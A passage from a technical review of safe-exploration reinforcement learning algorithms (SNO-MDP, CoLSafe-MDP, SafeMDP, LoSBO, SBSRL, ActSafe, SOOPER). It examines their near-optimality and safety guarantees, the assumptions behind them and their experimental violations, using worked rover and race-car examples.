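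The result holds if the agent may stop only when the reward interval of every certified state is at most ω wide. The benchmark policy's reward in the auxiliary MDP is then at most ω below its true reward at each step, so its value there is at least V* − ω/(1 − γ). The best policy in the auxiliary MDP has at least this value there. It stays in Y, where true rewards are no lower than auxiliary ones, so its true value is also at least V* − ω/(1 − γ). The agent's optimism in the second phase can reduce the value by up to another ω/(1 − γ), for a total loss of at most 2ω/(1 − γ).

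In the example, a few more measurements might narrow D's interval to between 0.85 and 0.95. The auxiliary policy then leads to D, and the rover earns 9. But meeting the condition uses up some of the time that ES² is meant to save, because the rover has to learn the rewards of certified states that it may have no reason to revisit.

None of this affects safety, and it may matter little when the reward is smooth, as in Wachi and Sui's experiments, because measurements in one cell then narrow the intervals in others. But in Murali and colleagues' Mars test, the reward of SNO-MDP with ES² hardly rose after exploration. One possible reason is that the rover settled too early for a place it knew well.

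### CoLSafe-MDP's guarantee

Murali and colleagues prove that CoLSafe-MDP, which replaces the GPs with local averages, reaches a policy with

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − 2β̄/(1 − γ)

where β̄ is the half-width that the confidence intervals must reach before the first phase ends. Because this phase covers every certified state, and the reward and safety intervals are equally wide, the algorithm has, by design, the reward-learning phase that SNO-MDP lacks. The half-width at a state also depends only on measurements near that state, so it does not creep upward while the agent is elsewhere.

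The guarantee is weak because it allows a large gap. β̄ must be larger than Lλ, the possible error from averaging over neighbouring cells, so with the published settings of L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the gap is more than 2 × 0.08/0.01 = 16. If the highest reward is 1, the maximum discounted return is 100. The limit of β̄ = 0.1 used in the earlier example gives a gap of 20.

With the smaller bandwidth of λ = 0.01, the designer can set β̄ = 0.01, which gives a gap of 2. But the rover then needs about 485 measurements in every cell, or 194,000 on a grid of 400 cells. The guarantee therefore becomes meaningful only when the method no longer shares information between cells.

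The stopping rule also doesn't check the condition that the proof needs. The proof requires the half-width β_t of the current reward interval to be at most β̄, but the rule checks the width of the safety interval after the agent has intersected it with all earlier ones. Suppose β̄ = 0.2 and the rover takes one safety measurement in a seed cell, which is 0.05 above the threshold h. With a half-width of 0.333, the safety interval runs from h − 0.283 to h + 0.383. Because seed cells are known to be safe, the rover cuts off everything below h, which leaves a width of 0.383. This is below the limit of 2β̄ = 0.4, so the cell passes, even though the half-width of the reward interval is still 0.333, which is above β̄. Checking β_t directly would fix this, and the bound on the length of the first phase would still hold.

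The benchmark is harder to identify, because Murali and colleagues do not say exactly which safe states their V* covers. Their proof assumes that the agent could follow the benchmark policy, which requires X⁻ to contain every state the policy visits. They cite Wachi and Sui's lemma on optimism, which relies on the theorem on complete exploration for this condition. Murali and colleagues' own first theorem shows only that the agent never enters an unsafe state, which would be true even of a rover that certified no states beyond the seed.

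The missing result can be proved for the safely learnable set R̄_ε(S₀) with ε = 2β̄. Suppose the first phase ends with every safety interval at most 2β̄ wide and X⁻ no longer growing. Then the lower bound in every certified state s′ is at least g(s′) − 2β̄. The definition of R̄_ε(S₀) assumes this same bound, so X⁻ contains R̄_ε(S₀). The theorem holds if V* refers to this set and the stopping rule checks β_t.

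With the published settings, this benchmark is modest. Since 2β̄ is more than 0.16, a cell can be used to certify its neighbour under the definition only if its safety value is at least 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 above the threshold. On the Mars map, where slopes of up to 29° are safe, this corresponds to a slope of at most about 17°. The rover may well certify more than that, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

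### PAC-MDP bounds and regret

Wachi and Sui adapted their proof from work on PAC-MDP algorithms, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". For an accuracy and a failure probability chosen in advance, a PAC-MDP bound limits the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward falls short of the optimum by more than that accuracy. The limit must be polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and the inverse of the accuracy.

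Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, define a safe version for agents that know the rewards but not the transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must avoid dangerous actions at every step, and the number of clearly suboptimal steps must again be polynomial. The comparison is with the best policy on a set of safe states and actions from which the agent can return to its initial safe set. (Their formula counts the steps at which the agent is better than the limit, but they evidently mean those at which it is worse.)

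SNO-MDP's theorem differs from this standard because the designer can't choose the gap to V* directly. The safety accuracy ε determines t*, which determines Σ, which determines the gap. A designer who wants a smaller gap therefore has to change ε, which also changes the benchmark. The separate count removes this link because ε determines the set of states, while ω determines how close the agent gets to the best policy on it.

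Another difference is that Roderick and colleagues measure the reward the algorithm will collect, including the effect of later changes of plan. Wachi and Sui's theorem is about the current plan, assuming the agent sticks to it. Suppose a rover with γ = 0.99 is one move from a cell that gives a reward of 1 per step, and its current cell gives none. A plan to wait one step and then move is worth 99 instead of 100. If the rover made this same plan again at every step, each plan would be nearly optimal, but the rover would never collect any reward. SNO-MDP should not keep waiting like this when its measurements add no new information, because its plan then stays the same, but the theorem alone does not rule it out. An agent that follows each plan for H steps before replanning avoids the problem if H is large.

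Knowing the transitions makes the task much easier than the one that most PAC bounds address. In a survey of such bounds, Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best possible rate for an agent that starts without any knowledge of a finite MDP and acts in episodes of H steps:

S·A·H³/ε²

episodes, apart from constants and logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is here the accuracy in value. For 500 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and an accuracy of 10, this is 25 million episodes. The rover with the same number of states needed about 17,000 reward measurements for a gap of 10, because it knows where each move leads and nearby rewards are similar. In both cases, halving the gap quadruples the amount of data.

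Regret accounts more strictly for the reward lost during learning, because it adds up the agent's shortfall from the beginning, including what a rover misses while exploring. Dann and colleagues show that neither low regret nor a PAC guarantee implies the other. An algorithm with low regret may still make serious mistakes infinitely often if they become rare enough, while one with a PAC guarantee may stay slightly below the optimum forever. Many PAC algorithms are designed to stop learning once they are within the chosen accuracy.

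SNO-MDP stops learning about safety in this way. In the corridor at ε = 0.3, a rover that ends its first phase with cells 0 to 2 certified collects a reward of 0.1 per step. It has no shortfall relative to V*, so its regret against V* stops growing. V_exact is the value of the best policy that perfect measurements would allow. Relative to V_exact, the rover loses 0.9 per step once the better policy has reached cell 4, or about 900 in a thousand steps, and this regret keeps growing.

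Dann and colleagues propose a stronger standard, Uniform-PAC, under which one algorithm must meet a PAC bound for all accuracies at once. Such an algorithm converges to the optimal policy and has low regret. For safe exploration, this suggests an agent that keeps measuring its expanders instead of stopping at a fixed ε. On most maps, it would eventually certify everything it could certify with perfect measurements, and could then achieve V_exact.

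But no polynomial bound on the time this takes can hold for every map. If g(2) in the corridor is 1 + η, the rover can reach cell 4 only after it has learned g(2) to within η. With a noise of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2, this takes about 400 measurements for η = 0.01 and 40,000 for η = 0.001. Until then, the rover's value in cell 0 is 6.561 below V_exact, however small η is. The number of steps with a shortfall of more than 1 therefore depends on the margin η, which can be arbitrarily small and is unknown to the rover. A benchmark with a fixed ε makes a finite bound possible by excluding states that the rover can reach only after resolving such small margins.

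## What the promise of no violations depends on

The safety proof is short and, unlike the proofs of near-optimality, needs no repair. If every confidence interval is correct and g never changes faster than L, every certified state is safe. The failure probability δ accounts only for an unlucky run of noise, not for mistakes in what the designer supplies beforehand: the seed, the transition model, the Lipschitz constant L, the norm bound B, the kernel and the noise level.

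### When an assumption is false

If a seed cell is unsafe, the rover is in violation before it has measured anything. The algorithm may also fail, because it sets the lower bound of a seed cell's interval to h and intersects that interval with every later one. Measurements far enough below h then leave an empty interval. An empty interval means that at least one interval was wrong, so an implementation could use it as a warning. In the SafeMDP example, cell 3 kept an upper bound of 1.49 although its true value was 1.6. After six measurements of 1.6, the new lower bound would be 1.51, which is above the old upper bound, so the intersection would be empty. But this check only works for cells that the rover has already entered.

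A wrong transition model can cause a violation even if every interval is correct. In the blocked corridor, with safety values 1.5, 1.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0, suppose the rover drives from cell 1 toward cell 2 but slides one cell too far, into cell 3, which is unsafe. If this happens in 1% of such moves, the chance of at least one violation in 100 such moves is 63%, whatever δ the designer chose.

Suppose the designer sets the Lipschitz constant L to 0.7 in the same corridor, where the correct value is 1. After one measurement in each of the first three cells, with a multiplier of 2, the lower bound in cell 2 is 0.72. Since 0.72 − 0.7 is positive, the rover certifies cell 3, which is unsafe, and may drive into it. The rover could not have detected the error from its earlier measurements, because g changes by at most 0.5 per cell between cells 0 and 2, and the only step steeper than 0.7 is the one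 into cell 3. Setting L too high is safe but may prevent exploration. With L above 1.5, the rover can never leave cell 0.

An error in the norm bound B matters most when the rover certifies cells from the GP alone. In an earlier example, the rover used B = 2 to certify cell 3 after noiseless values of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. If the true value at cell 3 is −0.1, the norm of g is at least 4.06, and the rover has certified an unsafe cell. Again, the rover could not have detected the error from its data, because those three values only imply a norm of at least 1.65, which is consistent with B = 2.

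On a finite map, a wrong kernel amounts to a wrong norm bound B. With a squared exponential kernel, every function on finitely many states has a finite norm, but the norm depends on the length scale. For two adjacent cells with values 1 and −1, the norm is 4.13 at a length scale of 2 and 8.06 at a length scale of 4. The problem is worse in continuous spaces, where a wrong length scale can mean that the true function may not belong to the kernel's function space at all, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

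Designers often fit the kernel to data. For the Mars tests of GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the kernel's length scale and variance using 1,000 noisy measurements taken at random locations on each map. They suggest that satellite images could supply such measurements on a real mission. A rover without measurements from an outside source could not tune its kernel this way, because it would have to visit places it had not certified as safe.

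The noise must average to zero. Suppose the sensor in the blocked corridor always reads 0.2 too high. After one measurement of 1.1 in cell 2, the lower bound there is 0.92, which is too low to certify cell 3 when L = 1. After five such measurements, the bound is 1.01, which is high enough. More data make this error worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The theorem for SafeMDP also assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, although Turchetta and colleagues describe the noise as Gaussian, which has no limit. The later theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan covers both bounded and Gaussian noise.

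### How wide the intervals must be

Even with correct assumptions, the rover needs the right multiplier for the standard deviation. In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues used √β with

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)

where γ_t is the maximum information gain (Γ_t in earlier sections) and B here bounds the squared norm. For B = 1, γ_t = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 659,000 and the multiplier about 812.

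These intervals are too wide to be practical for a rover. With g at 1.5 in cell 0 and L at 1, the rover can certify cell 1 of the corridor only once the half-width in cell 0 falls to 0.5. Because β grows with t, reaching that half-width with a noise of 0.1 takes about 213,000 measurements, or 148 days at one measurement per minute, even if γ stays at 5.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a multiplier of 1.41 in their formula. They explain that this aims for safety in each iteration, not over all iterations together. If the GP is an accurate model, a cell whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has an 8% chance of being unsafe. If ten such cells were independent, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 56%. Most cells a rover enters are well above the threshold, so the actual risk is usually much lower, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

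The tighter bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan closes most of this gap. Their proof splits the error of the GP's estimate into two parts. The first is at most Bσ and would remain even without noise, because the GP pulls its estimates towards zero where it has little data. The second comes from the noise, and a new inequality limits it at all states and times simultaneously. The two limits add up to σ times the factor introduced earlier, which is 5.2 for these numbers and R = 1. With a factor of this size, the rover could leave cell 0 after two measurements.

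For safety, as for the reward, Wachi and Sui use only the square root of this factor. The table compares the multipliers for the same B, γ, t and δ, with a noise level of 1:

| | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 812 | 1.4 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound | 5.2 | – |
| SNO-MDP | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| GoOSE | 13 | 3 |

The value for GoOSE is based on multiplying σ by the factor itself. Turchetta and colleagues call this factor √β but print the interval as μ ± βσ. Using the printed formula would raise the multiplier to 169, which would slow exploration but not endanger the rover.

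Removing the square root from SNO-MDP's formula is not quite enough. As Fiedler and colleagues note, the 2017 theorem requires a noise variance of at least 1 in the GP, while the rover's GP uses 0.01. For smaller variances they give a bound that follows from a 2012 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. In terms of the information gain I of the measurements actually taken, it is

B + (R/σ_n) √( 2(I + ln(1/δ)) )

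The difference matters because R is small for a precise sensor. In Wachi and Sui's formula, a small R makes the noise term close to zero, but here dividing by σ_n cancels this effect.

An example with a single cell shows that the lemma on the confidence intervals is false. The cell's true safety value is 0, B = 1, δ = 0.05, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. After one measurement, the information gain is 2.31 and the lemma's multiplier is 1.16. The interval misses the true value 24% of the time, although the lemma guarantees a probability of at most 5% over all time steps together. Without the square root, the multiplier is 1.36 and the probability is still 17%. The corrected formula gives a multiplier of 4.26, which is more than enough. SNO-MDP's safety theorem holds with this multiplier, but the bound on the exploration time grows with the multiplier's square and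 becomes about 13 times as large in this example. The theorem for GoOSE needs the same correction for precise sensors.

A designer can avoid the norm bound by assuming that the terrain really is a random draw from the GP. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, work in this setting and use the multiplier

√( 2 ln( 2|D| t² π² / (6δ) ) )

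where |D| is the number of options. For 400 cells, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 6.2. They need neither B nor a Lipschitz constant. But δ then refers to an average over random terrains, and the rover has to explore one particular terrain, which may be unlike anything the GP would typically produce.

### Violations in experiments

In the Mars experiments, SafeMDP took no unsafe actions in 2016, and neither did any of the methods that Wachi and Sui tested in 2020. However, each experiment used only one piece of terrain, and one successful run is compatible with almost any failure rate. The later test of SNO-MDP is better evidence because it had no violations in 100 random worlds. That makes a failure rate above 3% unlikely, at least for worlds of that kind and with a constant threshold.

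SNO-MDP's one violation in the September 2026 Mars test by Murali and colleagues happened while the rover was expanding its safe set. To reproduce SNO-MDP's earlier results, they had halved the length scale of the safety function and raised β from 2 to 4.1. If they used β as in the original formula, the multiplier rose from 1.41 to 2.02. Both changes should make the rover more cautious, yet it entered an unsafe cell.

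The terrain model could have caused the violation. Wachi and Sui had used a Matérn kernel for the heights on Mars, whereas Murali and colleagues carried over the settings from their random grid, where the safety kernel was Gaussian. We cannot tell from a single violation whether the kernel, the multiplier or something else caused it, but it does show that the absence of violations in the earlier experiments depended on their settings and terrain.

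CoLSafe-MDP had no violations in this test, but its safety also depends on a setting from the random grid, L = 0.08. On Mars, this means the tangent of the slope may change by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next, so going from level ground to a 30° crater wall would take at least eight cells. Murali and colleagues do not report whether their cratered terrain meets this condition or how they chose L. If it does not, the method's wide intervals may have prevented violations. These intervals always extend at least 0.08 below the estimate, so the rover can use a cell to certify its neighbour only if it estimates that cell's slope at 21.5° or less, although slopes of up to 29° are safe.

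Fiedler and colleagues studied violations more systematically, using SafeOpt, the bandit algorithm on which SafeMDP is based. They generated a random function with a known norm and set the threshold slightly below its average, so that a large share of the options was unsafe. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points, with a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope:

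| Multiplier | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| from the formula, with a norm bound of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| from the formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, with δ = 1%, so up to about 100 failures would have been acceptable. These numbers come from one function, and a less demanding threshold would have led to fewer violations. But they show that a multiplier of 2, which is common in practice, can fail in more than a quarter of runs even when the kernel, noise level and Lipschitz constant are right.

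The failure rate also varies greatly between functions. Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of measurements for each of 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. The intervals failed for an average of 2,727 sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. Good results on a few terrains are therefore weak evidence that the intervals will hold on the next one.

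### Where would B come from?

The formula worked in the SafeOpt test because Fiedler and colleagues had generated the function and knew its norm. They argue that nobody can currently derive a numerical bound on the norm from realistic knowledge about a practical problem. Mathematicians can express the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillations. These expressions help explain what the norm means, but a geologist cannot use them to turn knowledge of a plain into a value for B. Calculating the norm from function values at a finite number of points generally gives only a lower bound, and even that requires exact values.

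Choosing a very large B as a precaution can keep the rover from exploring. The open corridor, with safety values 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5, has a norm of 5.77 under the kernel with length scale 2, so a valid B must be at least 5.77. Suppose the rover certifies cells from the GP alone. Even after a perfect measurement in cell 0, the GP predicts 1.32 for cell 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the rover can certify cell 1 only if B is at most 2.8. It therefore never leaves the seed with a valid B. If it uses the Lipschitz test with L = 1, it can leave.

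For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), in which the GP has no influence on safety. After measuring y at a state s′, the agent certifies every state s with

y − E − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where E is a limit on the size of the noise. The proof takes one line: the true value at s′ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to s. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not merely probable. The agent still uses a GP to decide where to measure, but a poor kernel or multiplier can only slow it down. The designer can therefore tune the multiplier freely, even during a run.

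The same rule would work for a rover, since the conditions for reaching a state and returning from it do not depend on how the rover certifies states. But LoSBO has no guarantee of complete exploration. SafeOpt's proof of completeness relies on using the GP's intervals both to choose measurements and to certify states. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen. The comparison with V* assumes complete exploration, so without that guarantee it is no longer justified.

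The rule is also sensitive to outliers because a single measurement can certify a state. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the designer sets E = 0.3. In the blocked corridor, a reading of 1.3 in cell 2 would certify the unsafe cell 3. This requires an error of 0.4, which occurs about once in 32,000 measurements. Averaging several measurements would reduce such an error. CoLSafe-MDP does this and needs only a Lipschitz constant and a noise level, so it also addresses the problem of the unknown norm. However, its wide intervals weaken its guarantee of near-optimality.

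Both methods still need L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Murali and colleagues consider a Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. But Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating it during exploration, because the measurements for the estimate would themselves have to be safe. In the corridor with L = 0.7, for example, the rover would have had to enter the unsafe cell to discover its mistake. An engineer can at least check a Lipschitz constant against other knowledge, such as how sharply slopes change on similar terrain.

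Tokmak et al. still use the norm but estimate it from data, with recurrent neural networks and the scenario approach. They tested their method on simulated reinforcement learning tasks and on hardware. The scenario approach generally draws many random cases and derives a bound that probably holds for a new case from the same distribution. Such a bound applies to a real terrain only if the terrain resembles the random cases. In the example with values 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.1, the first three cells are consistent with a norm of 1.65, but with the fourth, the norm must be at least 4.06. An estimate made before the rover reaches the fourth cell can be high enough only if the method assumes that such a drop is possible.

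## Benchmarks when the dynamics are unknown or the constraint is cumulative

The rover in the corridor always knew where its next move would take it. A car on an unfamiliar surface does not know how far it will slide when it brakes. Its next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t

where f is an unknown function and w_t is random noise. The states are also continuous, so there is no list of cells to certify.

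Most algorithms for this setting certify policies rather than states, because the same state can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. For example, a car ten metres from a wall is safe if it brakes but not if it accelerates. The car drives in episodes of T steps, and someone returns it to the start after each one, so it doesn't have to find its own way back. For a policy π, J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. The policy counts as safe if J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is a fixed limit. This cumulative constraint limits the total cost per episode, averaged over episodes.

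### Sampling-Based Safe RL

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, starts with a rough model of the dynamics, for example from a simulator, and a bound B on the norm of that model's error. A GP for each coordinate of the state then gives confidence intervals for the next state.

A cautious car would work out the cost of each policy under the worst dynamics that these intervals allow. This is generally too hard to compute, so SBSRL uses random samples:

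1. Before the first episode, it draws M functions from the GP. Each is a complete guess at how the car moves.
2. Before every episode, it clips these functions to the confidence intervals obtained so far, replacing any value outside them with the nearest value inside.
3. It picks the policy with the highest reward under the GP's mean model, subject to two constraints. The policy's expected cost must be at most d − Δ_ζ under every one of the M sampled models, where Δ_ζ is a safety margin. And the standard deviations that the car expects to meet along its route must add up to at least a threshold d_σ.
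4. The car drives one episode with this policy, and the algorithm updates the GPs.
5. When no policy meets both constraints, the algorithm drops the second one and returns the best policy that meets the first.

The second constraint makes the car explore. If the most rewarding safe route is already informative enough, the constraint changes nothing. Other methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the designer has to find the right weight for that bonus.

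The safety proof needs only one good sample. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ one of the functions is within ζ of f everywhere, in every coordinate. Clipping cannot move it further from f as long as the intervals are correct, because f lies inside them. The expected costs of a policy under f and under this sample differ by at most

Δ_ζ = ζ · √d_x · T² · C_max / σ_w

where d_x is the number of state coordinates, C_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. A policy that costs at most d − Δ_ζ under all the samples therefore costs at most d in reality, and the car does not need to know which sample is the good one. The intervals can also fail with probability δ, so the guarantee holds for all episodes together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

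### The best policy the car can reach

Under the second theorem of Vignola and colleagues, the algorithm stops after a bounded number of episodes and returns a policy whose reward is within ε of that of the best policy in a set Π*_ξ,c. A policy belongs to this set if a continuous path of policies, all with true expected cost at most d − ξ, connects it to one of the initial safe policies. The margin ξ must be larger than ε + Δ_ζ.

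Each part has a counterpart in the corridor:

| Known transitions, safe states | SBSRL |
|---|---|
| safe seed S₀ | policies that cost at most d − Δ under all dynamics the initial model allows, for some Δ > 0 |
| safety test g(s) ≥ h | J_c(π) ≤ d |
| accuracy ε | margin ξ |
| certifying one cell from the next | changing a policy by a small amount |
| safely learnable set R̄_ε(S₀) | Π*_ξ,c |
| benchmark V* | highest reward in Π*_ξ,c |

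The proof resembles the one for SafeMDP. When the algorithm stops, the expected uncertainty is low under every certified policy. The threshold d_σ is low enough that each such policy's reward under the mean model is within ε/2 of its true reward, and its cost under each sample is within ε of its true cost. Suppose some policy in Π*_ξ,c is not certified. The path between it and the seed then contains an uncertified policy that hardly differs from a certified one, so its uncertainty is hardly greater. Its true cost is at most d − ξ, so its cost under every sample is at most d − ξ + ε plus a negligible amount. This is less than d − Δ_ζ, so the policy must be certified, which is a contradiction. The certified policies therefore include all of Π*_ξ,c. The car may overestimate the reward of the policy it returns by ε/2 and underestimate that of the best policy in Π*_ξ,c by ε/2, which gives the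 gap of ε.

The old benchmark excluded some safe cells when the map was coarse. The new one is less restrictive in this respect because policies can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so only the margin ξ remains as a restriction.

Π*_ξ,c can be empty, whereas R̄_ε(S₀) always contains the seed. If d = 15 and Δ = 2, the initial policies may have costs as high as 13. With ξ = 3, only policies with costs of at most 12 qualify, which may exclude all the initial ones. If no policy qualifies, the theorem guarantees nothing about the reward. The designer can avoid this by choosing ε and ζ small enough that ξ can be at most Δ.

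The set can also leave out good policies. Suppose a stack of tyres stands in the middle of the track, and the initial policy passes it on the left, although the route on the right is faster. Any gradual change from one route to the other includes policies that drive into the tyres. If those policies violate the safety constraint, the benchmark is the best route on the left.

### How many samples the theorem needs

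The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) )

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from a GP with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. With two state coordinates, B = 2 and δ = 5%, this is at least 163 samples even if φ(ζ) were zero.

φ(ζ) is large because ζ has to be tiny. For episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, a margin Δ_ζ of 1 requires ζ to be about 0.000007, so one of the random functions would have to match the true dynamics to within that distance everywhere. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their GP experiments and 5 for the race car, so their results support the method but do not test the theorem.

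### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

In the first two tests, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, once on a fixed pivot and once on a moving cart. The limits were 6 for the pendulum's angular velocity and 1.5 for the cart's distance from the centre. These limits presumably apply at each step, although Vignola and colleagues describe them as limits on the total over an episode. The pendulum could not meet a total limit of 6, because swinging it up takes half a turn, and with a time step of 0.05 seconds the angular velocities would add up to at least 63. SBSRL's tests follow the set-up in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), whose plots fit the per-step reading because they show the safety limit as a box around the permitted states.

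The table compares three ways of sampling the dynamics. It gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, and a reward closer to zero is better:

| Sampling method | Pendulum, final reward | Cart-pole, final reward | Cart-pole, largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw functions once, then clip them | −190.3 ± 1.1 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | 0 |
| Draw new functions before each episode | −195.6 ± 7.0 | −275.1 ± 1.1 | 0.025 ± 0.057 |
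| Draw each transition independently | −185.5 ± 2.6 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | 0 |

The violation figures are consistent with one of the five runs exceeding the limit by 0.127 and the other four staying within it. None of the methods violated the pendulum's limit.

The main experiments used the third method, which is fast but not covered by the theorems. The planner also penalised violations instead of ruling them out, and Vignola and colleagues set the exploration threshold by hand. A version that enforced the limit only under the mean model violated it in both tasks. Relying on the mean model is the same mistake as trusting the mean estimates of g in the blocked corridor.

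The third test used a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second. To cope with delays, it used the last five measurements of seven state variables and two controls, 45 numbers in all. This is too many inputs for a GP, so five neural networks modelled the dynamics. They first learned from 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, collected by a safe but mediocre policy.

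In 75 further episodes, repeated three times, SBSRL improved on this policy and kept the cost within the limit. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost predictions had higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and light contact with the tyres could still count as safe under the limit of 15.

### ActSafe: exploring before earning

Like SNO-MDP, ActSafe separates exploration from reward maximisation. For a fixed number of episodes, it picks the certified policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty along its trajectory, and then it maximises the reward.

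Its certification test is close to the Lipschitz test in the corridor. If a certified policy π′ has an expected cost of at most P(π′) under all plausible dynamics, ActSafe certifies every policy π with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

The distance D takes the place of L·d(s, s′). If the two policies' actions differ by Δa in every state, then, apart from upper limits on each term,

D = T · ( L_c + T · C_max · L_f / σ_w ) · Δa

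where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The benchmark is the best policy that H such steps can reach when the true cost replaces P and the limit is d − ε. As and colleagues prove that ActSafe stays within the expected-cost limit in all episodes and ends within ε of this benchmark.

The steps are extremely short. If T = 100, both Lipschitz constants and C_max are 1, and the noise level is 0.1, two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 are about 100 apart, which equals the largest possible cost of an episode. A slack of 1 is enough to certify only policies whose actions differ from the current policy's by about 0.00001. Changing the actions by 1 would take around 100,000 steps, and the bound on the number of episodes is proportional to H + 1. SBSRL's bound does not depend on the length of the path, but both bounds grow roughly with the sixth power of T,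 so doubling the episode length multiplies them by 64.

The practical version of ActSafe drops D and accepts any policy whose cost is at most d under all plausible models. The ActSafe paper describes this set of policies as smaller than the original, but it can also be larger. If the model is accurate enough, the set includes safe policies far from every certified one, such as the route on the other side of the tyres. The same is true of SBSRL's certified set. Like R̄_ε(S₀), the benchmarks of both algorithms are therefore minimums that an agent can exceed with luck.

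In pendulum and cart-pole tests by As and colleagues, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety limits. A version of ActSafe without pessimism and an exploration method that ignored safety both violated the limits but reached higher rewards. In a later pendulum test, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes.

In tests with camera images, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the comparison methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But the tests did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps, when the agent collected the data it needed to calibrate its neural networks. The result therefore applies only to safety after this unsafe initial period.

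### What a limit on expected cost allows

SBSRL's benchmark excludes the route to the right of the tyres because a car that changes its policy gradually would have to drive into the tyres before reaching that route. But a limit on expected cost also allows abrupt changes. Suppose the initial policy has zero cost, the limit is 15, and no episode can cost more than 1,000. Before each episode, the car could choose at random between the initial policy and an arbitrary untested one, picking the untested one with a probability of 1.5%. Its expected cost would never exceed 15, and it could learn about the route on the right without first driving into the tyres.

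With a limit on expected cost, a known safe policy with some slack can thus replace the safe seed, and the benchmark can be the true constrained optimum, the best policy that meets the limit. A limit at every step rules out such lotteries, except those that fit within the failure probability δ. Under the expected-cost limit, however, an agent could have the worst possible accident about once in 67 episodes and still satisfy the constraint.

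### SOOPER and its regret bound

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces an algorithm, SOOPER, that is measured against the true constrained optimum. The agent has a safe but mediocre prior policy and can switch to it in the middle of an episode. Before each action, it computes

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking action a and following the prior policy from then on. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it lets the prior policy act.

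The agent plans in a simulation that ends as soon as it would have to switch to the prior policy. Its reward at that point is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid switching where it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty makes it explore.

The paper's theorems state that the expected cost is at most d in every episode and that the regret over N episodes is at most of the order of

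Γ^{7/2} · √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode goes to zero. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than those of SBSRL and ActSafe, which concern only the policy at the end. It rests on a strong assumption: from every state, the prior policy must have an expected cost no higher than the optimal policy's. A prior policy that has only ever driven slowly would also have to be good at rescuing a fast car.

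However, both theorems fail when the transitions are random, because the rule compares the cost incurred so far with a limit on the expected cost. Suppose d = 1 and γ is close to 1. Each detour has a 9% chance of a crash that costs 10, and the prior policy takes no detours. Before the first detour Φ is 0.9, so the agent may take it. If it does not crash, the cost so far is still zero, so Φ is again 0.9 and the agent may take another. Over ten detours the chance of a crash is 61%, and the expected cost is 6.1, six times the limit. The agent knows the dynamics perfectly in this example, so learning more would not help.

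The rule should subtract each detour's expected extra cost from the budget, whether or not a crash follows. The first detour would then use up 0.9, leaving too little for a second. The episode's expected cost equals the prior policy's expected cost plus the expected sum of these deductions, so it would stay within the limit.

For the regret bound, suppose that in 1% of episodes a gust of wind causes a cost of 10, whatever the agent does. The expected cost is only 0.1. After the gust there are no further costs, and the optimal policy would earn 100 while the prior policy earns 50. But the cost so far is now above the limit, so SOOPER keeps following the prior policy. It loses 0.5 per episode on average, so its regret grows in proportion to N. Counting only the costs that the agent's own choices cause would solve this example too, but someone would have to prove the regret bound again for the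 new rule.

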